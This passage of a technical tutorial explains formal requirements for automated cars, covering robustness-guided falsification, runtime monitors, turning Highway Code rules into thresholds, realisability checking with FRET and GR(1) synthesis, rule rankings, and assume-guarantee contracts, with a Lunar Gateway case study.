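"Always" takes the smallest number in the bottom row, so the value is 1 and the run satisfies the requirement. If the car had started braking half a second later and the gaps had stayed the same, the hardest braking between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds would have been 2 m/s². Both numbers at 0.5 seconds would then be −1, and so would the value of the run.

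That −1 no longer has a clear unit, because the rules compare metres with metres per second squared. The two have similar sizes here, so this does little harm. A requirement that mixes road speed with engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute causes more trouble, as results from the tools described next show.

### Searching for a violation

*Falsification* is a search for a simulated run that violates a requirement. For the car, it would go as follows:

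1. Engineers describe a scenario by a few numbers, for instance the speed of the car ahead at ten evenly spaced moments.
2. A simulator plays the scenario and returns the signals.
3. A program computes the robustness value.
4. A search algorithm uses the values so far to pick the next set of numbers.
5. The search stops when a value falls below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a simulated vehicle must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search for a violation varies ten numbers that control the throttle and brake. Full throttle for the first part of the run gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of 0.42. Full throttle throughout violates the requirement, with a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness value of −0.21. Pass-or-fail verdicts alone would not distinguish the near miss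 from a run in which the car stays parked, so they could not guide the search toward a violation.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on simulated gearboxes, a pacemaker, an aircraft and a line of five cars, among other systems. Each tool searched ten times for a violation of each requirement it attempted, with up to 1500 simulations per search. The report names no winner, because each tool did well on some requirements and badly on others, and several covered only part of the set.

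One of the gearbox requirements illustrates the problem with units. If the engine stays below 3000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Whenever the engine peaks at 3500, the robustness value is 500 regardless of the vehicle's speed, so it gives the search no information about speed. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the eight tools, reduces it by computing numbers for some parts of a formula and only true or false for the rest.

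Many of the benchmark requirements are easy to violate. In a comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues covering 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, random sampling violated 12 in all ten runs. The speed limit of 120 is harder to violate, and random sampling never did. Part-X, a method for estimating the share of possible inputs that lead to a violation, gave an upper bound of 0.07% for the speed limit, with 95% confidence.

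Language models have recently done well as the search algorithm. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the requirement, the signal names and the results of earlier simulations, and asked it for the next input. This beat or tied the best 2025 competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements. GLLMPro, a similar tool in the 2026 competition, broke the speed limit on its first simulation in all ten runs. That was an easy case, since anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" would try full throttle. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. On a neural network that positions a magnet, gpt-5-mini found a violation in only one run out of ten, while random sampling found one every time, after 39 simulations on average. gpt-5-mini was allowed 100 simulations per run, so that limit explains little of its failure.

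Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that a system meets its requirement. In the 2026 competition, no tool found an input that pushes the pressure in a simulated steam condenser out of its required range. FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026, had found one in all ten of its runs, taking 45 simulations on average. Reported violations need checking too, so the organisers replay the inputs. Some results from the tool FalCAuN failed this check because it evaluates signals at discrete steps and can miss what happens in between.

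### Watching a live run

A *runtime monitor* computes verdicts while the system operates. It has only the run so far, so it needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated", namely "not yet known". For the braking requirement, a monitor works like this:

1. At each step, it reads the gap and the braking.
2. If the gap is below 40 m, it opens an obligation with a deadline one second away. The verdict on this obligation is "not yet known".
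3. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² or harder before the deadline, the verdict becomes "satisfied".
4. If the deadline passes first, the verdict becomes "violated" and stays so.

In the table above, the gap first becomes unsafe at 0.5 seconds, the verdict is still open at 1.0 seconds, and the car meets its obligation at 1.5 seconds. If the requirement applies to an entire drive, its best possible verdict before the drive ends is "not yet known", so it is more useful to report each obligation separately.

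A monitor can also track an upper bound on the final robustness value. For the requirement "always at least 40 m", successive gaps of 45, 42 and 41 m give bounds of 5, 2 and 1 m. The falling bound gives some warning before a violation, whereas the verdict "violated" arrives only once the requirement is broken, which may be too late to prevent a crash.

Harper and colleagues list several uses for monitors on the road, including alarms for a human operator, automatic safety reactions, and logs for accident investigators or insurers. They note that a reliable reference to judge the data against can be hard to get in a moving vehicle. This is a serious weakness for the automated car, because if the detector overestimates the gap by 6 m and the monitor uses the same detector, the monitor reports a safe gap right up to the crash. A monitor with its own sensor could catch the error. Engineers can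 similarly use monitors to check the assumptions themselves.

### From "do not cut in" to a number

All these procedures need a threshold, but driving rules often don't give one. Rule 163 of the Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly, "but do not cut in". *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) uses this as an example of a rule that suits humans but not machines. Drivers have to judge for themselves how soon they can return without cutting in.

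Harper and colleagues translate such rules one clause at a time, and a single rule can easily need five to ten checks. They first rewrite the clause as a question that an outside observer could answer and then turn the question into logic. In their model of overtaking, "cutting in" becomes two quantities. One is the clearance, meaning the distance to the overtaken vehicle when the car begins to move back, and the other is the angle at which the car steers. With a minimum clearance $c$, the first part becomes:

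$$G(\textit{starts\_moving\_back} \to \textit{clearance} \ge c)$$

Rule 163 gives no value for $c$. Harper and colleagues describe a small clearance with a sharp angle as an aggressive style and a large clearance with a gentle angle as a relaxed one, and they tried several combinations.

The same rule tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Here Harper and colleagues borrowed a number from Rule 126, which has a table of typical stopping distances. Their formula, fitted to that table, gives about 43 m at 20 m/s. Maierhofer and colleagues had a similar problem with German law, under which the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. They used this formula:

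$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_p^2}{2a_p} + v\,t_d$$

Here $v$ and $a$ are the speed and maximum braking of the car behind, $v_p$ and $a_p$ are those of the car ahead, and $t_d$ is the reaction time. With their values of $a = 10$ m/s², $a_p = 10.5$ m/s² and $t_d = 0.3$ seconds, and both cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance is about 7 m.

A driver might summarise both rules as "don't get too close", yet one threshold is six times the other. The stopping distance in Rule 126 assumes a human driver and gives no credit for the distance that the vehicle ahead covers while it brakes. The German version subtracts that distance and assumes a computer's reaction time. Both choices are defensible. *SanDRA* reuses the German formula to keep a language model's driving decisions safe, so a choice of this kind can spread well beyond the paper that made it. (The 2025 paper is *SanDRA* (2025).)

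"Cut in" has a different meaning in the German rules. Maierhofer and colleagues say that a vehicle cuts in if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the automated car's lane and is heading into it. This definition sets no limit on distance or speed, so a gentle lane change 100 m ahead also counts. It is meant to excuse the car behind, which gets 3 seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to restore a safe distance. A formula that uses the name `cut_in` may therefore have little to do with what Rule 163 forbids.

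### Who chooses the number

Maierhofer and colleagues started from German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing any logic, they restated each rule in more precise natural language so that lawyers could check it. The paper lists the numbers needed for the rules in a table of "user-defined parameters". For example, German law allows cars to pass slow traffic on the right at a "slightly higher speed", and the table sets the limit at 5.55 m/s, or 20 km/h. Traffic counts as congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at 10 km/h or less.

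Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, wrote its own interpretation of the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other. Its five rules, called responsibility-sensitive safety, include "Do not cut-in recklessly", and a mathematical model defines them exactly. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how researchers went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand. Where two "should" rules conflict, their system lets the car choose which to obey, if either. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) also turned the Code's advice on speed and following distance into explicit conditions and thresholds.

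The effect of such choices is visible when researchers test human drivers against the resulting formulas. Maierhofer and colleagues checked over 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and about 37% obeyed every rule tested. These figures may mean that most drivers break the law, or that the formulas are stricter than the law as people apply it. We can't tell which from the recordings without court rulings on the individual cases.

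### Is it still the same rule?

One objection is that the precise version is a different rule. Suppose engineers set the minimum clearance for moving back at 15 m. A car that moves back 15.1 m in front of a motorcyclist in heavy rain meets the requirement, and one that moves back 14.9 m in front of a parked lorry on a dry, empty road violates it. Most drivers would judge these cases the other way round. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the Code relies on its readers' background knowledge, and that a formal version may have to reintroduce all of that hidden complexity. Engineers can add conditions for rain, motorcycles and parked vehicles, but the list has no obvious end.

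They could instead define cutting in by its effect, so that the overtaken driver must not have to brake. This is closer to the purpose of the rule but harder to test, because the verdict would depend on how another person reacts. A nervous driver might brake for a reasonable manoeuvre, and a distracted one might not brake for a dangerous one. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that any assumption about other drivers puts safety in question once it fails.

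Vague wording also has a purpose in law. According to Maierhofer and colleagues, traffic rules are usually imprecise so that courts can judge cases despite a lack of evidence. A fixed number takes away the court's discretion. They argue that an automated car provides the missing evidence because it records its surroundings. This answers the point about evidence, but a court may also want discretion to treat an emergency differently from impatience, and a recording of distances doesn't help with that.

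Somebody always interprets a rule, and writing it as a formula makes the interpretation visible. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out that the examiner in a driving test judges the learner against a personal interpretation of the Highway Code, which nobody can inspect in advance. With a formula, anyone can see that Maierhofer and colleagues allow 3 seconds after a cut-in, and can argue that it should be 2. Critics have already challenged Mobileye's rules in this way, objecting that they focus on preventing the automated car from causing an accident rather than on avoiding accidents altogether.

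The objection is correct that the two rules differ, so passing the check does not show that a car obeys the law. The reply holds only if the thresholds are public, which a manufacturer may not want. If they are public, robustness values can settle some disputes without another test drive. For example, if a run has a value of 3 m for a minimum clearance of 15 m, its smallest clearance was 18 m, so it would fail a regulator's preferred minimum of 20 m.

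## Conflicts and missing assumptions in a set of requirements

Requirements that are each clear and testable can still be impossible to meet together. Whether they conflict depends partly on which variables the system controls. An automated car controls its brakes, so braking is an *output*, while the behaviour of the cars ahead and behind, which it does not control, is an *input*.

### Consistent, realisable, vacuous

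A set of requirements is *consistent* if at least one run satisfies all of them. "The car brakes at every step" and "the car never brakes" are inconsistent.

A set is *realisable* if some system can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions. Take the requirement that the car brakes at a step if and only if the car ahead brakes at the next step:

$$G(\textit{braking} \leftrightarrow X\,\textit{lead\_braking})$$

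This is consistent, because a run in which neither car ever brakes satisfies it. But no system can guarantee it, because whatever the automated car predicts, the car ahead may do the opposite. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, gives a similar example and remarks that realising it "requires clairvoyance".

A *strategy* is a rule that picks the outputs at each step from the inputs received so far. A set of requirements is realisable if

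$$\exists\,\text{strategy } f\;\;\forall\,\text{allowed input sequences } x:\;\text{the run of } f \text{ on } x \text{ satisfies the set.}$$

The order of the quantifiers matters. For every sequence of inputs, there is a sequence of outputs that satisfies the formula above, but choosing those outputs requires knowing the inputs in advance. According to Pnueli, researchers around 1981 treated realisability and consistency as the same thing, which works only if the environment cooperates fully. Rosner argued in 1988 that a system should meet its specification even in a hostile environment.

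A run satisfies a requirement *vacuously* if the requirement's condition never arises. For example, "Whenever the gap is unsafe, the car brakes within 1 second" holds vacuously on every drive along an empty road. Vacuity can also remove a conflict. Two requirements for a hospital infusion pump specified different flow rates in the same operating mode, but a pump that never enters that mode satisfies both. An early analysis attributed the set's unrealisability to these two, but the conflict arises only with a third requirement, which forces the pump into the mode.

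Proofs don't reliably reveal such problems. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes student teams who wrote requirements for a system's components and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole system. Every team completed the proofs, but only one team's component requirements could be implemented. The other teams' requirements contradicted each other for certain inputs, and many of the proofs succeeded only because the requirements were wrong.

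### Two rules about braking

Suppose the automated car has two rules:

- Whenever the gap ahead is unsafe, the controller shall immediately brake hard.
- Whenever another car follows closely, the controller shall not brake hard.

$$G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to \textit{hard\_braking}) \qquad G(\textit{tailgated} \to \neg\textit{hard\_braking})$$

The first requirement protects the car ahead and the second the car behind. They are consistent, since many runs satisfy both, but not realisable, because when both inputs are true at the same step, the controller would have to brake hard and not brake hard.

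The formulas cannot express that a careful driver might have slowed down gently beforehand, because nothing in them connects braking with the gap. Engineers could add that connection as an assumption about how the cars move, but another car that cuts in can still make the gap unsafe from one step to the next.

A simpler assumption removes the conflict:

$$G\,\neg(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \wedge \textit{tailgated})$$

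A controller that brakes hard exactly when the gap is unsafe now satisfies both rules. However, other drivers have no reason to behave as this assumption requires. In dense traffic, the gaps in front and behind shorten together, so the two conditions are likely to coincide.

A specification also places no restriction on behaviour that follows a forbidden input, as Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. A controller that never braked again after one moment with a short gap ahead and a car close behind would still count as correct.

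### How FRET checks a set

FRET includes a realisability check, which works as follows:

1. The user marks each variable as an input or an output.
2. FRET splits the requirements into groups that cannot interfere with each other.
3. A solver checks each group.
4. For an unrealisable group, FRET can look for the smallest conflicts and give a counterexample for each.

FRET splits the requirements by linking any two that share an output. Requirements connected by a chain of links form a group. The two braking rules share *hard_braking*, so they go into the same group, while a rule about door locks goes into another. Shared inputs don't create links, because two requirements can depend on the same input without conflicting. Mavridou and colleagues proved that the whole set is realisable exactly when every group is, provided that the assumptions concern only inputs.

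The solver then looks for *viable* states. A state $s$ is viable if, for every input $a$ that the assumption $A$ allows, the system can move to a next state $s'$ that obeys the requirements $G_T$ and is itself viable:

$$\textit{Viable}(s) = \forall a.\,\big(A(s,a) \Rightarrow \exists s'.\; G_T(s,a,s') \wedge \textit{Viable}(s')\big)$$

The definition refers to itself, so one way to compute it is to start with all states, remove every state in which some allowed input leaves no permitted response, and repeat until nothing changes. The requirements are realisable if a permitted starting state remains. For the two braking rules, the first round removes every state, because the input "short gap, car close behind" never has a permitted response. With the added assumption, every state remains.

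To diagnose a conflict, FRET drops requirements and repeats the check until it finds a *minimal unrealisable core*, a subset that would become realisable if any one member were removed. The counterexample for the braking rules is one step long, but conflicts can also span several steps. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, by Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, gives two requirements for an autopilot in its manoeuvre state. If the pilot is in control and the sensor data are good, the autopilot must switch to standby and stay there for 5 steps. If the system is "supported" and the sensor data are good, it must switch to a transition state within 5 steps. Neither requirement mentions the other's first condition, so a reader could easily miss that both can apply at once.

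Splitting requirements into groups can save a lot of time. Mavridou and colleagues divided the autopilot's 13 requirements into three groups, which cut one algorithm's running time from 25 minutes to 7 seconds. A later change to the solver brought the time down to 0.6 seconds, so part of the original delay came from the solver. The same algorithm hit its 12-hour limit on a NASA flight-control computer with only nine requirements. After the researchers rewrote those nine long requirements as 79 short ones and split them into 38 groups, it finished in 16 seconds. In a related component, they found a requirement that mentioned no outputs. It was presumably an assumption mislabeled as a requirement, since no system can guarantee what its inputs will be.

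The check does not always give an answer. The problem is undecidable in general when numbers can be of unlimited size, and the check returned "unknown" for some sets of requirements with non-linear arithmetic. *Plenty to FRET About* notes that FRET's check also doesn't support liveness, and that it ignores the probability in a probabilistic requirement and checks the rest.

### Goals that recur

Liveness requirements, such as "the car returns to its cruising speed again and again", need other algorithms. For linear temporal logic in general, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton, a graph that processes runs step by step, and the other to making the automaton deterministic.

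This difficulty matters in practice. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses 1,586 specifications from a 2025 competition for tools that build systems from temporal logic. The organisers' data list 458 as realisable, 419 as unrealisable and 709 as unknown. In the paper, language models write candidate designs, and a model checker tests them and returns any counterexamples to the language model. This approach outperformed the dedicated tools. Its answers can be trusted because a design that passes the model checker proves that the specification is realisable.

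The usual way to reduce the cost is to restrict the formulas. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, use a form called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

$$(G\,F\,p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G\,F\,p_m) \to (G\,F\,q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G\,F\,q_n)$$

If every assumption $p_i$ recurs forever, then every goal $q_j$ must recur forever. For the automated car, one such formula is $G\,F\,\neg\textit{tailgated} \to G\,F\,\textit{cruising}$, which means that if the road behind is clear again and again, the car must be at its cruising speed again and again. A specification can also include starting conditions and rules for single steps.

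Each $p_i$ and $q_j$ is a plain statement about a state, so the algorithm can skip both slow translations and work directly on the states. It uses three nested loops. The outer loop finds the states from which the system can keep visiting all the goals in turn. The middle loop finds those from which it can get one step closer to the next goal. The inner loop adds states where the system can wait because an assumption has not yet come true again.

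The effort grows with $m\,n\,N^2$, where $N$ is the number of states. This is far better than doubly exponential growth, but $N$ doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give about a billion states. Tools handle this by processing large sets of states in one operation.

Some requirements need rewriting to fit the form. "Every request eventually gets a grant" fits if the engineer adds a variable that records whether a request is open, because the goal then becomes "again and again, no request is open". Other requirements don't fit at all, such as a list of separate promises, each with its own recurring condition.

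### Satisfying the formula by breaking its assumption

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false. On a single-lane road, the automated car could stop for good and let a queue build up behind it. The road behind would never be clear again, so the formula would no longer require the car to return to its cruising speed.

Real synthesis tools produce solutions that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells that a robot shares with a moving obstacle. The robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The sensible strategy is to wait until the obstacle clears the passage between the rows. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a robot that stays forever in a corner the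 obstacle needs to visit. This makes the assumption false, so the specification no longer requires the robot to visit its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, after any finite part of a run, the surroundings can still fulfil the recurring assumptions about them. Their algorithm needs a fourth nested loop, though its running time grows at the same rate as before. The requirement excludes the parked robot and the permanent traffic jam, but it does not cover cases where the surroundings violate an assumption on their own.

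*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) sets out four goals for a system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, meet them as well as possible when the assumptions fail, try to meet them when success isn't certain, and help its environment fulfil the assumptions. Traditional synthesis from temporal logic achieves only the first goal.

### Inferring a missing assumption

A failed check can suggest what assumption is missing. If no strategy works for the system, the surroundings have a *counter-strategy*, a way of choosing inputs that forces a violation whatever the system does. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses it in a loop:

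1. Compute a counter-strategy.
2. Generate candidate assumptions that would rule it out.
3. Add one of them and check again.
4. If the set is still unrealisable, repeat with the new counter-strategy.

In the braking example, the counter-strategy is to make the gap unsafe while a car follows closely. Assuming "nobody ever follows closely" or "the gap ahead is never unsafe" would rule it out, but each excludes far more than necessary. "The two never happen together" is weaker and still sufficient. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) explains that such methods are usually designed to find the weakest sufficient assumption when no other information about the surroundings is available.

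The weakest assumption isn't necessarily true, because the algorithm uses only formulas, not facts about traffic. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn of assumptions "engineered primarily to support controller realisability" rather than to describe the real surroundings. Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices turns on a shared connection. It must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant any while it is switched off. Someone could switch it off forever, so the requirements are unrealisable until the engineers add the assumption that it is always on.

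Suppose the arbiter is then switched off during use. An earlier repair method deleted both the broken assumption and the rule against grants while the arbiter is off. Georgescu and colleagues prefer to weaken the assumption to "the arbiter is on again and again", which fits what happened and keeps every guarantee. In each of their five case studies, they found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

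The same repair, assuming that the bad combination always passes eventually, would not make the automated car's two braking rules realisable. An arbiter can postpone a grant until it is on again, but a car with an unsafe gap has to brake immediately.

### Ranking the rules

Engineers can also decide in advance which rule gives way in a conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method for doing this, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance, and a *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car always has a least bad option. For example, it may cross a double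 line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane.

The scores have to reflect how serious a violation is. A speed-limit rule that scores any speeding as 1 would treat one second over the limit the same as an hour, so Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. They also allow two rules to remain unranked. If the rules for staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles are unranked, passing close to an obstacle within the lane and crossing the line to give it more room are incomparable, and developers have to rank the rules before the planner can choose.

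Strict ranking can give odd results. Suppose the automated car has these options, with the impact speeds known:

| Option | Impact with the car ahead | Impact from the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | none | 6 m/s |
| Brake moderately | 0.5 m/s | none |
| Don't brake | 8 m/s | none |

If "don't hit the car ahead" ranks first, the car brakes hard to avoid a gentle touch in front, even if this causes a serious collision from behind. Ranking by liability could give the same result, since a driver who hits the car ahead is usually at fault. Censi and colleagues give an example of ranking by liability in which a car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle and be at fault.

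Weights avoid this result but weaken the ranking. If the score is the square of the impact speed and the first rule counts 100 times as much as the second, the penalty is 25 for moderate braking and 36 for hard braking, so the car brakes moderately and touches the car ahead. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues chose weights in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) because a strict ranking would have required several optimisations in every planning cycle, ten times a second. Their controller needs only one, which takes a median of 28 milliseconds, and it records which rules it relaxed and by how much. They acknowledge that a large enough gain on a low-priority rule can outweigh a violation of a high-priority one. Their four tiers are safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Following distance is in the last, so gentle braking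 takes priority over keeping a distance, though not over avoiding a collision.

The right order of the rules also depends on the situation. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs to rank, so *ScenicRules* (2026) groups similar rules to let users reorder whole groups for settings such as dense traffic. Uncertain outcomes also make it harder to score an action against the rules. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), pedestrians walk beside the road, and slowing down may make them more likely to step out because they think the car is yielding. A planner can't score "slow down" on the collision rule without estimating how likely they are to step out.

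Ranking also changes what a check can establish. Every rulebook is trivially realisable, because it permits any outcome if the alternatives are worse. Written exceptions keep the pass-or-fail verdict. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes traffic rules with layers of exceptions, such as a ban on crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. The second braking rule could become:

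$$G\big((\textit{tailgated} \wedge \neg\textit{gap\_unsafe}) \to \neg\textit{hard\_braking}\big)$$

The set is now realisable without any assumption about other drivers. The car behind loses its protection whenever the gap ahead is unsafe, and this exception is explicit in the formula.

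## Contracts between components

Different teams, often at different companies, build a car's detector, brakes and planner (the part of the controller that decides when to brake). Each team relies on facts about parts it doesn't control. Engineers record these facts in a *contract* for each component, which consists of an assumption about everything around the component and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. If the contracts fit together, engineers can derive a property of the whole car without looking inside any component, and can later replace one component without redoing the rest.

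### A contract as two sets of runs

Formally, a contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is the set of runs on which the assumption is true and $G$ is the set of runs on which the guarantee is true. In the detector's contract, $A$ could contain all runs in daylight, and $G$ all runs on which the measured gap is never off by more than 2 m. A component satisfies the contract if each of its runs in $A$ is also in $G$. A detector that is off by 10 m at night can therefore still satisfy this contract.

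The *saturated* form of a contract makes this freedom explicit by adding every run outside the assumption to the guarantee. With $M$ for the set of all runs:

$$G_{\text{sat}} = G \cup (M \setminus A)$$

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states that a component "owes nothing" once a behaviour breaks its assumption. Saturating a contract extends its guarantee to include every behaviour that breaks the assumption. This doesn't change which components satisfy the contract, but it makes guarantees comparable. For example, under a daylight assumption, the same detectors satisfy "the error is at most 2 m" and "the error is at most 2 m or it is dark", even though the two guarantees are different sets of runs.

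The other standard definitions also apply to saturated contracts, and the versions here follow Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*. A contract $(A_2, G_2)$ *refines* $(A_1, G_1)$ if

$$A_2 \supseteq A_1 \quad\text{and}\quad G_2 \subseteq G_1.$$

A refined contract assumes no more than the original and guarantees no less. Any component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so engineers can substitute it safely. A detector with a 2 m error in daylight and at dusk would be a safe substitute for the detector above. A detector with a 1 m error that needs direct sunlight would not be, because it makes a stronger assumption despite its better accuracy.

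*Composition* gives the contract of two components that work together:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2 \qquad\quad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \,\cup\, \big(M \setminus (G_1 \cap G_2)\big)$$

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption admits every run in $A_1 \cap A_2$, as well as every run on which at least one component breaks its contract. Runs of the second kind never occur while both components work properly, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them. One component's guarantee can therefore discharge another's assumption. Suppose the planner assumes an error of at most 3 m and the detector keeps it below 2 m in daylight. An error above 3 m in daylight then means that the detector has broken its contract, so nothing outside the car has to rule it out.

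### The contract of the whole car

Suppose that all runs meet the conditions of the earlier braking calculation (equal speeds of 20 m/s, a reading of 20 m, a steady error, instant brakes). The planner commands full braking when the reading falls below 20 m. The three contracts are:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | daylight | the error is at most 2 m |
| Brakes | dry road | full braking gives at least 5 m/s² |
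| Planner | the error is at most 3 m, full braking gives at least 5 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | at least 2 m remain once both cars have stopped |

The planner's 2 m comes from the same arithmetic as before. With an error of 3 m, the true gap is at least 17 m when braking starts, and it shrinks by 15 m.

To derive the contract of the whole car, start with all five assumptions and remove those that another component takes care of:

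1. In daylight, the detector keeps the error to 2 m, which is less than 3 m, so the planner's assumption about the error goes.
2. On a dry road, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², so the planner's assumption about braking goes.
3. No component controls the light, the road or the car ahead, so these three assumptions stay.

The contract for the whole car therefore assumes daylight, a dry road and a car ahead that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and it guarantees that at least 2 m remain between the two cars. The composition formula gives a longer contract that also includes the error and other internal quantities. The longer contract refines the short one, so a buyer can rely on the short one alone.

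The direct calculation for a 2 m error left 3 m to spare. The contracts establish only 2 m because the planner's guarantee is the same for every error up to 3 m. A guarantee of "at least 5 m minus the error" would recover the other metre but make the contract more complicated.

### A detector with a 4 m error

Now suppose a cheaper detector guarantees an error of at most 4 m. The derivation fails at step 1, because 4 m is more than 3 m.

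In a sunny run with an error of 3.5 m, the detector meets its contract. The planner's assumption is false, so the planner also meets its contract whatever it does, even if it never brakes. The composed contract can exclude this run only by assuming that the error is at most 3 m. But the error arises inside the car, and no light, road or traffic conditions ensure that it stays that small. If engineers state the assumption in terms of the surroundings alone, no surroundings satisfy it, so the guarantee for the whole car never applies.

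The car in the example still stops with at least 1 m left, because the planner brakes at a reading of 20 m, when the true gap is at least 16 m. The engineers could write a new planner contract that assumes a 4 m error and guarantees 1 m. This contract does not refine the old one because its guarantee is weaker, so anyone who relied on the 2 m has to recheck their work. Alternatively, the engineers could raise the planner's braking threshold to 21 m, which restores the 2 m guarantee.

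They could also work backwards from the whole car to the detector. The *quotient* of two contracts is the most permissive contract for a missing component, given a contract for the whole and contracts for the existing parts. Here it requires an error of at most 3 m whenever the car's assumptions hold, so the original detector was 1 m more accurate than necessary. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* proposes computing requirements this way when an AI agent designs the missing component, because an agent's training doesn't include the contracts of a particular architecture.

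### Tools and early uses

Engineers can do the car's derivation by hand, but real systems have too many variables and conditions for that. AGREE, an older tool, verifies a model of a system's architecture against the contracts of its components. OCRA turns a similar question into a list of formulas to prove. With either tool, a designer must first write the contract for the whole system. For the car, the designer would enter the 2 m guarantee and its three assumptions, and the tool would check that this contract follows from those of the components.

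*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that instead computes the contract of the whole from those of the parts. The tool can also compute quotients and *merge* contracts, which means combining several for the same component, such as one about timing and one about power. Its contracts originally had to use true-or-false propositions or linear inequalities. The car's contracts are linear inequalities because each compares a quantity with a constant.

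Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, applied Pacti to a spacecraft rendezvous and to the thermal management of an aircraft. A related study, *Early Design Exploration of Space System Scenarios Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, used Pacti to compose contracts for the successive steps of a small spacecraft's mission to meet an asteroid. Analysing tens of thousands of combinations of step sequences and operational requirements took just over a minute. This speed helps engineers compare many rough options early in a design, but it gives little indication of how well the contracts describe the finished spacecraft.

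### NASA's Lunar Gateway

Gateway was to be a space station orbiting the Moon, uncrewed for long periods and only in intermittent contact with Earth. Its highest-level software, the Vehicle System Manager, would plan activities, allocate resources and respond to faults. Each module had its own manager, and several partners, some of them international, supplied the modules.

This arrangement gave the software team a practical reason to use contracts. In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain that during development the team could test only against simplified versions of the module managers. The real ones would arrive at the end, when errors are expensive to fix. With contracts, the team could check its own software against the guarantees specified for each module, while the module's builders checked that it met them.

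The team derived the contracts from the main use cases and broke them down into contracts for smaller components. They wrote the contracts in TLA+, a formal language based on temporal logic, and used a model checker to look for problems such as deadlocks, in which two processes wait for each other forever. According to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023), a runtime monitor called R2U2 would check a separate set of contracts on the station and report its verdicts to the Vehicle System Manager.

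One example from Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, concerns a shared resource. The assumption is that the resource is active, and the guarantee is that exactly one of three tasks is using it:

| Step | Resource active | Tasks using it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | A | true |
| 1 | yes | B | true |
| 2 | no | none | inactive |
| 3 | yes | A and B | false |

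At step 2 the contract holds only vacuously, which R2U2 reports to engineers as a separate verdict, "inactive". In the tool's older syntax, engineers had to write a separate formula for each of the three verdicts.

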